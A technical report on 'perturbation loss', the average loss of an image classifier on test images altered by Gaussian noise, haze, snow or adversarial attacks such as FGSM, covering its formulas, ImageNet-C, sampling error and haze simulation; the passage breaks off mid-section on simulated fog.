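# Perturbation loss: measuring image classifier robustness under Gaussian noise, haze, snow and adversarial perturbations

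## What perturbation loss measures

Perturbation loss is the average loss of an image classifier on test images that a tester has altered. The alteration, or perturbation, may be random noise, simulated haze or snow, or a change computed to fool the model. It should not change the correct label, so a stop sign behind a little snow is still labeled as a stop sign. Engineers measure perturbation loss because ordinary test results come from clean photographs, while a camera on a car or in a road tunnel also produces noisy and foggy ones.

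Perturbations are either corruptions or adversarial perturbations. Corruptions, such as noise, haze and snow, do not depend on the classifier. An algorithm computes an adversarial perturbation to raise a particular classifier's loss on a particular image, within a size limit called the budget, ε.

"Perturbation loss" is not a standard name. Some papers use it for a measurement on test images, and others for a term in the training objective. This report covers the test measurement.

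### From an image to a loss

An image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. From these the network computes one raw score for each class. The raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

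The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

Testers can score the outcome in several ways. Cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_y$, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. Confidence is that probability itself, though some authors mean the probability of the predicted class, right or wrong. The error rate is the share of images with a wrong predicted label. Suppose a classifier knows only three classes and the image shows a truck:

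| Image | Logits (truck, car, ship) | Probabilities | Predicted label | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | truck | 0.17 |
| Light noise | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | truck | 0.60 |
| Heavy noise | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | car | 1.41 |

Light noise does not change the predicted label, so the error rate stays at zero, but confidence falls by 0.30 and the loss more than triples. Heavy noise also changes the predicted label. A drop in confidence cannot exceed 1, whereas cross-entropy has no upper bound. Cross-entropy is 4.6 when the correct class has a probability of 0.01, and 9.2 when that probability is 0.0001.

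A tutorial for Captum, Facebook's open-source toolkit for examining neural networks, shows a similar pattern in a small real network classifying a photograph of a truck. On the clean photograph, the truck class has a logit of 13.05 and a probability of 0.9997. A mild blur barely changes either number. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, lowers the logit to −0.07 and the probability to 0.042. The cross-entropy loss therefore rises from about 0.0003 to 3.2.

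### The general formula

For one type of perturbation $t$ at one strength $s$, perturbation loss is the expected loss over test images and over random draws of the perturbation:

$$L_{t,s}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{T \sim (t,s)}\big[\ell(f(T(x)),\,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a test image with correct label $y$, $T$ is one random draw of the perturbation (for example, one pattern of noise), $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the loss for a single image. In practice, a tester alters each image one or more times and averages the losses. The loss increase is this average minus the clean loss, which is the average loss on the unaltered images.

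The number of draws can matter a good deal. In the Captum tutorial, 100 random rotations of the truck by up to 30 degrees gave a mean probability of 0.88 for the correct class, but the probabilities for single rotations ranged from 0.19 to 0.9998. One draw per image may be enough when the test set has thousands of images and only the average matters, but it gives little information about any one image.

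Adversarial perturbations need a different inner step, because the attacker searches for the most harmful change and does not draw one at random. The inner average becomes a maximum:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv},\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) bases robust training on this inner maximum, and cross-entropy is a common choice for $\ell$. If the budget is zero, the only allowed perturbation is $\delta = 0$, so the expression equals the clean loss.

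A combined score is a weighted sum over types, after averaging over the strengths $S_t$ of each type:

$$S(f) = \sum_t w_t \, \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{s \in S_t} L_{t,s}(f), \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

If light and heavy noise were the only perturbations in the truck example, the score would be 1.01 against a clean loss of 0.17, a loss increase of 0.84. The formula looks tidy, but whoever computes it has to settle five things:

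- which types of perturbation go in;
- how strong each one is;
- which score $\ell$ to record for each image;
- whether to rescale the results before adding them, as mean corruption error does by dividing a model's error rates by those of a reference model;
- what weight each type receives.

Two laboratories can make all five choices differently and still report their results under the same name. The weights are perhaps the least examined of these choices. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness with probabilities that should approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but its benchmark score weights every corruption type equally.

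### Three notions of robustness

The same paper separates three properties that the word "robustness" tends to blur together. Hendrycks and Dietterich write all of them in terms of the predicted label alone, without a graded loss:

- Corruption robustness, $\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$, is accuracy averaged over corruptions $c$.
- Perturbation robustness, $\mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(e(x)) = f(x))\big]$, is the stability of the prediction under small changes $e$ that take no account of the classifier.
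- Adversarial robustness, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta) = y)$, is accuracy under the worst small change within a budget $b$.

Their use of "perturbation" for small changes only is narrower than the sense that perturbation loss requires, which covers all three cases.

The formula for stability does not include the correct label $y$, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer before and after the perturbation scores perfectly. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give the extreme example of a constant classifier, which is useless even though no perturbation can change its output. Perturbation loss compares each prediction with the correct label, so it penalises errors the classifier already made on the original image as well as new ones. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical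 and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes perturbation loss from stability as "corrupted-instance" and "prediction-change" robust loss, respectively. It also notes that a perturbation can change the true class itself. For example, if snow completely buries a traffic sign, the image no longer shows a sign to classify, and a high loss on it does not indicate a flaw in the classifier.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling signals inside a network, made the network VGG-19 more accurate on corrupted images but less stable under small changes. Another network, ResNet-18, changed its predicted label 15.6% of the time between neighbouring frames of a sequence in which only the scale of the image shifted slightly. A flip rate needs a careful definition because it can count altered copies or whole images. *Same Answer, Different Representations*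 (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, reports both the share of perturbed copies that change the answer and the share of images with at least one such copy. If each image has ten altered copies and exactly one of them changes the answer, the two figures are 10% and 100%.

The gap between average and worst case is usually wider still. On about 500 test images, the network in the Captum tutorial had an accuracy of 57% on unaltered images, 49% on average under random rotation, and 7.5% when only the worst of 100 rotations counted for each image. The two rotation figures differ only in how the results for each image were combined. FGSM reduced accuracy to 3%. Other measures lie between the average and the worst case. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), for example, uses the probability that a prediction survives a random perturbation.

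Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, uses a toy problem to show why good results under random noise guarantee nothing about the worst case. Each input has $n$ coordinates, each +1 or −1, and each coordinate matches the correct label with probability 0.51. When $n$ is large, a classifier that adds up the coordinates is almost always right, because the small surplus of matching coordinates adds up. Random noise mostly cancels in the sum, so it does little harm. But an adversary who can move each coordinate by 0.5 can push them all in the same direction, which shifts the sum by $n/2$, far more than the surplus. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has substantial adversarial loss on this problem, while a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 has almost none.

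Nakkiran's definition also clarifies the adversarial formula of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Their formula puts the minimum outside the probability, so read literally, it describes one change $\delta$ shared by all images. Nakkiran puts the maximum inside the average, so each image gets its own worst change, which matches adversarial perturbation loss.

### The ImageNet-C data set

To measure corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption to them by algorithm:

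| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption types has five levels of severity, from barely visible to destructive, which makes 75 combinations. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) gives the total as 3.75 million images, since each combination is applied to 50,000 validation images. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity. For example, each foggy image has its own fog pattern. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG corruption.

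Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C test corruptions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They provide four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise and snow, but it has fog instead of haze and no adversarial perturbations. A score over Gaussian noise, haze, snow and adversarial perturbations therefore needs additional test data.

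### One name, several quantities

The perturbation loss metric comes from fortiss, a research institute of the German state of Bavaria. It measures how much probability an image classifier loses on the correct class under Gaussian noise, haze, snow and adversarial perturbations, so "loss" has its everyday meaning here.

An early version of perturbation loss appears in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018). It applies several transformations to each image, from simple rotation to FGSM, records the largest drop in the network's output, and averages these drops over the test set. In the paper's example, FGSM causes the largest drop for a picture of a car, from a probability of 0.91 to 0.69, so that image contributes −0.22. The metric captures the worst case only among the transformations tested, and a stronger attack could lower the output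 further.

Later that year, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) released the metric in *nn-dependability-kit*, an open-source toolbox for safety engineers. They tested a German traffic sign classifier under seven perturbations, including Gaussian noise, haze, fog, snow and FGSM, and reported the average and maximum drops in probability. For one sign, "end of no overtaking zone", Gaussian noise cut the probability from 100% to 16.6%. Over the complete data set, the maximum drop under haze and fog was close to zero, while FGSM and snow exposed clear weaknesses. The haze result holds only at the strength they simulated, since almost any network would withstand a thin enough haze.

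Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, describe the metric as covering hardware noise (Gaussian), weather (snow and haze) and deliberate adversarial noise. They applied it in two industrial projects, one of which used a network to look for signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Gaussian noise reduced the network's confidence by about 50% on images of diseased eyes but only 10% on images of healthy eyes. Salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters isolated black and white pixels, reduced it by 5% and 80% respectively. The developers guessed that Gaussian noise hides the small lesions, whereas isolated specks look like lesions. The project's data set held 9,316 diseased and 25,810 healthy cases, so the average loss under Gaussian noise would be about 21%, which doesn't match the loss for either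 group.

The other project used an object detector, a network that also locates what it recognises, to find pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. The standard detector lost 95% of its confidence under each of six perturbations, including haze and snow. The loss seems to have reached a ceiling, since it was the same for all six. After further training on noisy images, one improved model lost between 92% (Gaussian noise) and 94.5% (snow). This improvement is so small that the metric barely separates the two models at these perturbation strengths.

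Other papers use the same name for a loss used in training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning*, study methods that learn a distance between examples, so that a new example can take the label of its nearest neighbours. Their perturbation loss, a weighted term added to the existing training objective, penalises a training example that lies too close to its nearest adversarial example. *Federated Self-supervised Domain Generalization for Label-efficient Polyp Segmentation* (2025), on outlining polyps in medical images, maximises a perturbation loss in one stage of training to find difficult altered images for the model to learn from in the next stage. Values of either loss describe a step in training and cannot be compared with test results.

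Perturbation loss, as a test measurement, often goes by another name. For example, Nakkiran's "noise-robust loss" is perturbation loss for uniform random noise, with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. But "robustness loss" in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) is a training term. It is lower when the model represents an image and its altered copy by similar lists of numbers, and it doesn't use correct labels.

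## Loss under Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value of an image. It resembles the electronic noise of a camera sensor and has one parameter, the standard deviation σ. It is simple enough that a short calculation predicts much of its effect on the loss.

### The procedure

1. Resize the image to the classifier's input size and scale the pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1.
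2. For each pixel value, draw a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it.
3. Clip the result: replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.
4. Apply the classifier's usual normalisation, run the classifier and record the loss.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, then average over draws and over images.

For $N$ images and $K$ draws per image, with $n_{ik}$ standing for one array of standard normal numbers, the result is

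$$\hat L_\sigma = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(f(\mathrm{clip}(x_i + \sigma n_{ik})),\, y_i\big)$$

Noise has to be added after the image is resized and before it is normalised. Normalisation subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a constant, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to 25.5 on the 0–255 scale only if the noise is added first. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) lists two common sets of constants. One divides by 0.5, and the set that comes with OpenAI's CLIP models divides by about 0.27. Noise of 0.1 added after normalisation therefore has a real strength of 0.05 for the first kind of model and 0.027 for the second. Resizing a noisy image to a smaller size weakens the noise because it averages neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues calculate that going from 384 × 384 to 224 × 224 with proper smoothing leaves only about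 a third of the noise energy per pixel.

Saving noisy images as JPEGs can also change the result. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network they had trained on noisy images. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the published JPEG files. Averaged over all five severities, JPEG storage lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points for this network and only 4 for an ordinary network.

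Finally, the tester should compute the loss for each noise draw and then average the losses, rather than averaging the logits first. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 4 logits in one draw and trails it by 2 in another. The two cross-entropy losses are 0.02 and 2.13, with a mean of 1.07, but the loss at the average lead of 1 is only 0.31. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) point out in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* that the loss of the average output cannot exceed the average loss when the loss function is convex, as cross-entropy is. They use the loss of the average output in training as a substitute that takes less compute, but it would be too favourable as a test result.

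### What clipping does to the noise

Clipping hardly affects mid-grey pixels at moderate noise. With σ = 0.1, a value of 0.5 reaches a limit only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations. But clipping cancels all negative noise on a black pixel (value 0) and all positive noise on a white one. Black pixels therefore brighten by 0.4σ on average, white pixels darken by the same amount, and the root-mean-square change for both falls from σ to 0.71σ.

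Clipped noise slightly lowers contrast as well as adding grain, and images with large black or white areas receive less noise than the nominal σ. At σ = 0.4, clipping alters about 21% of draws even at mid-grey. The calculations in the rest of this section ignore clipping, so they are most accurate when σ is small and few pixels are close to black or white.

### How many images and draws

The measured average varies for two reasons: a different sample of images would have different losses, and so would different noise on the same images. Let $B$ be the standard deviation of the expected noisy loss from image to image, and $W$ the standard deviation between draws for one image. The standard error of the average is then

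$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B^2 + W^2/K}{N}}$$

With the illustrative values $B = 1.5$ and $W = 0.5$:

| Images | Draws per image | Classifier runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.016 |

Using ten times as many images cuts the standard error of the loss by two thirds, while using ten times as many noise draws per image barely reduces it. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a test on 10,000 images with one draw each would measure the loss to within about 0.03. The same test would measure an error rate of 30% with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points.

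Extra noise draws per image help more when the tester wants the loss increase, because subtracting each image's clean loss from its noisy loss removes much of the variation between images. If the increase varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.6, then 1,000 images give a standard error of 0.025 with one draw and 0.020 with ten. Pairing losses by image also helps when comparing two classifiers, provided both receive the same images.

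Estimating the error rate on a single image takes far more draws. If a classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong, 100 draws have a 37% chance of containing no errors, and 1,000 draws yield about 10 errors, give or take 3.

### The small-noise approximation

For weak noise, a Taylor expansion predicts the loss without any sampling. Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss as a function of the pixel values, $g$ for its gradient and $H$ for its Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For a noise array $\eta$,

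$$\ell(x+\eta) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top \eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top H \eta$$

*Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (2019) then averages each term over the noise. The first term is constant. The second averages to zero, because every entry of $\eta$ has mean zero. The third is a sum of products $H_{ij}\eta_i\eta_j$. For two different pixel values the product averages to zero, since the entries are independent, and for $i = j$ the square averages to $\sigma^2$. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace:

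$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\eta)] \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Averaged over the test images, the left side is the perturbation loss and the first term on the right is the clean loss.

The loss increase under weak noise measures average curvature. If the loss slopes in some direction, a step one way raises it and the opposite step lowers it by the same amount, so the effect of the slope cancels over many draws. Where the loss bends upwards, the rise on one side exceeds the fall on the other, so an average increase remains. The trace divided by the number of pixel values is the average curvature over all directions. An adversary can pick the uphill side every time, so the slope matters most for small attacks.

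Slope and curvature are sometimes related, though. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) works out a case in which the probability of the correct class is a linear function of the pixels. In that case, the trace of the Hessian equals the squared length of the gradient, so a steep loss also means a high noise loss.

The full Hessian for a 224 × 224 colour image has about 23 billion entries, but Hutchinson's estimator can approximate its trace without computing them all. It averages $v^\top H v$ over several random vectors $v$ whose entries are +1 or −1. The difference between the gradients at $x + hv$ and $x$, divided by a small step $h$, approximates $Hv$. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) used ten vectors and a step of 0.001, and found much the same results with five or twenty vectors. Its curvature score is based on the trace of $H^2$, which counts both upward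 and downward curvature as positive, so the score does not convert directly into a noise loss.

### Where the approximation fails

A two-class linear model shows how accurate the approximation is. Let $m$ be the correct class's logit minus the other class's, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of this difference under noise. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the approximate loss increase is $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class.

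| Clean lead $m$ | Spread under noise $s$ | Approximate loss increase | Exact loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0131 | 0.0134 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.25 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0006 | 0.062 |

The approximation is meant for cases like the first row. In the second row, the noise is so strong that the true loss grows only in proportion to σ, while the approximation grows in proportion to σ². The third row is a bigger problem because modern classifiers are very confident on many clean images. At a lead of 10, the loss is almost flat and its curvature is close to zero, but some noise draws move the image to where the loss is steep, so the approximation is too low by a factor of about 100.

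*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) extends the expansion to the next term, which is proportional to σ⁴. Doubling σ therefore multiplies the curvature term by 4 and the neglected term by 16. Including a further term won't fix the approximation's other problems. Many networks are piecewise linear in the pixels, with kinks between the pieces, and derivatives at one image contain no information about kinks some distance away. Clipping gives the noise a nonzero mean on pixels that are black or white, so the slope term no longer cancels completely. The error rate has no useful Hessian because it is flat except where the predicted label changes.

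For these reasons, the formula is better for explaining noise loss than for replacing measurements of it, especially since running the classifier on noisy images takes little compute.

### Why random noise does less harm than an attack

In a linear model with lead $m = w^\top x + b$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead by $w^\top\delta = \|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the weight vector $w$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is Euclidean length. An adversary points $\delta$ directly against $w$, so $\cos\theta = -1$. For a random direction in the space of $d$ pixel values, $\cos\theta$ averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. Random noise therefore has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as an adversarial perturbation to change the lead by the same amount.

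A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8. This noise typically moves the lead only as far as an adversarial perturbation of length 0.1. If that adversarial perturbation were spread evenly, it would change each pixel value by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one step on the 0–255 scale.

In 2015 Fawzi and colleagues proved the square-root relation for linear classifiers. In their running example, each image shows a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by an amount $a$ in the first class and darker by $a$ in the second. A linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy by adding up the pixels and ignoring the line. With 50 × 50 pixels and $a$ = 0.01, an adversary can make it fail by shifting every pixel by 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.5. Random noise of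 σ = 0.2 has a length of 10, twenty times that of the adversarial perturbation, but causes an error in 0.6% of draws.

For a linear model the noise error rate even determines the distance to the nearest error exactly. If a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies cross the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, then the boundary lies at distance

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ford and colleagues give the example of an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In CIFAR-10, a data set of small images with 3,072 pixel values, the noise itself has a length of about 5.54, some 24 times as far. The formula also shows that $\sqrt d$ is a scale and not a fixed ratio. For a 224 × 224 colour image, noise that causes 1% errors is 167 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, and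 noise that causes 15% errors is 374 times as long.

### Tests on real networks

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so experiments must determine whether it behaves like a flat one. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied noise that is partly random and partly adversarial. They picked a random subspace of $m$ dimensions and searched within it for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted label. The search is fully adversarial when $m$ equals the input dimension $d$, and the direction is completely random when $m = 1$. For nearly flat boundaries, their theory predicts that this perturbation is $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one overall.

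They tested the small network LeNet on two data sets of small images, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured ratio by the predicted one, so 1 means perfect agreement. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10, even when the subspace had only 1% of the dimensions. An attack confined to a random 1% of directions therefore needs to be only about ten times as long as an unrestricted one.

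For a single random direction, the 2016 evidence is weaker than the close agreement in the table suggests. The table stops at 1% of the dimensions, which for VGG-19 still leaves the attacker about 1,500. The theory's limit on curvature becomes stricter as $m$ shrinks, and Fawzi and colleagues judged from plotted cross-sections that real boundaries met this limit down to about 0.1% of the dimensions.

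Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested purely random noise. They increased the noise on each image until a chosen fraction of draws changed the predicted label, then divided the length of the noise by that of the shortest adversarial perturbation they could find. Their first experiment used uniform noise at several degrees of sparseness and a fraction of 1.5%. To predict this ratio, they fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. The predictions remained accurate when they used the same constant for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images.

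Franceschi and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with Gaussian noise, using 30,000 ImageNet images and a fraction of 15%. They added noise only to nearly white pixels, to roughly imitate sensor noise that grows with brightness. The theory predicted a ratio between $\tfrac12\sqrt d$ and $2\sqrt d$, or roughly 190 to 780. The ratio was within this range for most images, but above it for some with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so noise there is not in a random direction for the classifier. The test is loose because the upper limit is four times the lower one, but it confirms that the ratio is in the hundreds.

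Ford and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from noise errors to adversarial distance. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps to raise the loss. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, they also tested a network trained on adversarial examples. Most results lay close to the line that relates σ to distance in a linear model. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than its noise results predicted.

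The attacks in all three studies may not find the nearest error. The measured adversarial distances are therefore upper limits, and the true gap between random and adversarial noise may be larger.

### What noise error implies about the nearest error

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to bound the distance from noisy images to errors. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies wrong, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This holds for every classifier, however curved its decision boundary. For example, if the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies are within about 0.23 of an error.

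The theorem does not cover the clean image at the centre. A CIFAR-10 classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5 from a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 almost always moves the image a distance of about 5.54, so this classifier would misclassify nearly every noisy copy, yet no perturbation shorter than 5 could fool it on the clean image. Real networks don't seem to behave like this, but the evidence is experimental.

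There is an exception on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network resists small adversarial perturbations, apparently by rounding pixels to black or white, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ranking the two by accuracy under noise would therefore give the wrong order for robustness to these perturbations.

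A low error rate under noise gives even less assurance. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image contain no error, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At σ = 0.1, a flat decision boundary with that error rate would be only 0.27 from the image, and a curved one could be closer. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, a linear model's nearest error would be more than 5 away only if its error rate were below $10^{-15}$, which is too low to verify by sampling.

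Results for one wrong class can also be misleading, because another class may have a much closer error. At σ = 0.08, the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The linear formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189, a good match. But an untargeted attack found an error at 0.024, which the classifier labeled "indri", a kind of lemur.

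Noise tests are useful for checking claims about adversarial robustness. Several published defences appeared to work only because they hid the gradients that attacks rely on. Noise tests don't use gradients, and Ford and colleagues found that these defences did not improve robustness to noise.

### Measurements of current models

In the largest recent comparison, Kim and colleagues measured the ImageNet accuracy of 1,174 pretrained models with and without Gaussian noise. The table shows six vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process the patches together. Rank 1 is the most accurate of the 1,174 models.

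| Model | Patch and input size (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Rank, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ImageNet-1K only | 32, 224 | 74.9% | 58.4% | 1075 → 569 |
| Base, ImageNet-1K only | 16, 224 | 79.2% | 62.2% | 862 → 487 |
| Base, ImageNet-1K only | 16, 384 | 81.1% | 60.2% | 676 → 524 |
| Base, CLIP pretraining | 16, 224 | 85.3% | 67.1% | 182 → 340 |
| Base, larger labelled data set | 16, 224 | 85.1% | 74.5% | 203 → 96 |
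| Large, larger labelled data set | 16, 224 | 85.8% | 76.6% | 141 → 55 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under noise. The CLIP model and the base model below it differ by 0.2 points on clean images but by more than 7 under noise. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the gap under noise to the normalisation constants. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges the noise before it enters the network, and they calculate that CLIP's constants can make the worst-case sensitivity up to 1.91 times as high. When they fine-tuned one CLIP model on photographs of pets, switching to the other constants raised its accuracy on noisy test images from 76.3% to 87.2%.

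They also conclude that larger patches make a model more robust, but the results for the pretrained transformers support this less than the rankings suggest. They judge robustness by the change in rank, and the first model in the table, which has larger patches, rises 506 places. But its accuracy falls by 16.5 points, almost as much as the 16.9 points lost by the model with smaller patches, and it remains the less accurate of the two under noise. It rises more places largely because it starts from a lower rank. Their experiments with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, support the claim better, because accuracy under noise improved when they trained versions with larger filters in the first layer. The table also shows the effect of input size, with the 384-pixel model performing better on clean images and worse on noisy ones.

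*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* tests CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 models under nine image perturbations, including Gaussian noise. It measures how much a model's internal representation of an image changes as the perturbation's strength varies, rather than the model's loss. These representations changed less in CLIP's vision transformers than in its convolutional networks of similar size under all nine perturbations.

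## Loss under simulated haze and snow

Haze and snow affect some parts of an image more than others, unlike Gaussian noise, which affects all parts alike. Haze hides distant objects more than near ones, and snow covers only parts of the scene. A tester therefore has to choose how to simulate the weather as well as how severe to make it, and published tests differ widely on both.

### The haze model

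Haze changes a photograph in two ways. Droplets and dust scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they also scatter daylight into the lens. Li, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Single-Image Dehazing and Beyond*, give the standard model, which combines both effects:

$$I(u) = J(u)\,t(u) + A\,\big(1 - t(u)\big), \qquad t(u) = e^{-\beta d(u)}$$

Here $J(u)$ is the clear image at pixel position $u$, $I(u)$ is the hazy image, and $d(u)$ is the distance from the camera to the object at that pixel. The coefficient β sets the density of the haze. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the airlight $A$ is the brightness of the haze.

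Suppose the airlight is 1 and β × depth is 1, so $t$ is about 0.37. A pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.63 ≈ 0.71, and a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.85. The contrast between them falls from 0.40 to 0.15. Haze multiplies the difference between any two pixels at the same distance by $t$, whatever the airlight. With an airlight of 0.5, the same two pixels become 0.39 and 0.54, which are darker than with an airlight of 1 but still 0.15 apart.

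The effect of a given β depends on the unit of depth. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) gives visibility in uniform fog as 2.996/β, the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05. Fog is defined as having a visibility below 1 km. If β is 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 metres, and a car keeps 67% of its contrast at 20 metres and 14% at 100 metres. Li and colleagues draw β between 0.6 and 1.8 for their indoor training images. If those depths are in metres, visibility is between 1.7 and 5 metres.

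Simulated haze is deterministic once the tester fixes β, the airlight and the depths, so one run per image gives the exact loss. Some testers vary these settings. Li and colleagues, for example, draw the airlight at random between 0.7 and 1.0, separately for each colour channel, which gives the haze a slight tint. The loss is then an average over draws, as it is for noise.

The loss levels off in very dense haze. As β grows, every pixel approaches the airlight, so all images turn into the same blank picture and perturbation loss approaches the average loss on that picture. Rounding removes the remaining detail earlier. At β × depth = 5, a contrast of 0.4 shrinks to 0.0027, less than one step on the 0–255 scale. Haze that an attacker chooses to fool a particular classifier is an adversarial perturbation.

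### Fog in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich simulated fog in ImageNet-C with a random cloud texture, which does not require the depth data that ImageNet photographs lack. The diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating artificial height maps, produces the texture. It starts with a coarse grid and gives each midpoint the average of its four neighbours plus a random offset. It then halves the grid spacing, shrinks the offsets and repeats until every pixel has a value. The finished texture $P$ has values from 0 to 1.

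YAMLE, an open-source machine learning library, includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. Its fog function adds the texture to the image with weight $c$ and then rescales the sum, where $m$ is the brightest value in the clear image:

$$I = (J + cP)\,\frac{m}{m+c} = J\,t + mP\,(1-t), \qquad t = \frac{m}{m+c}$$

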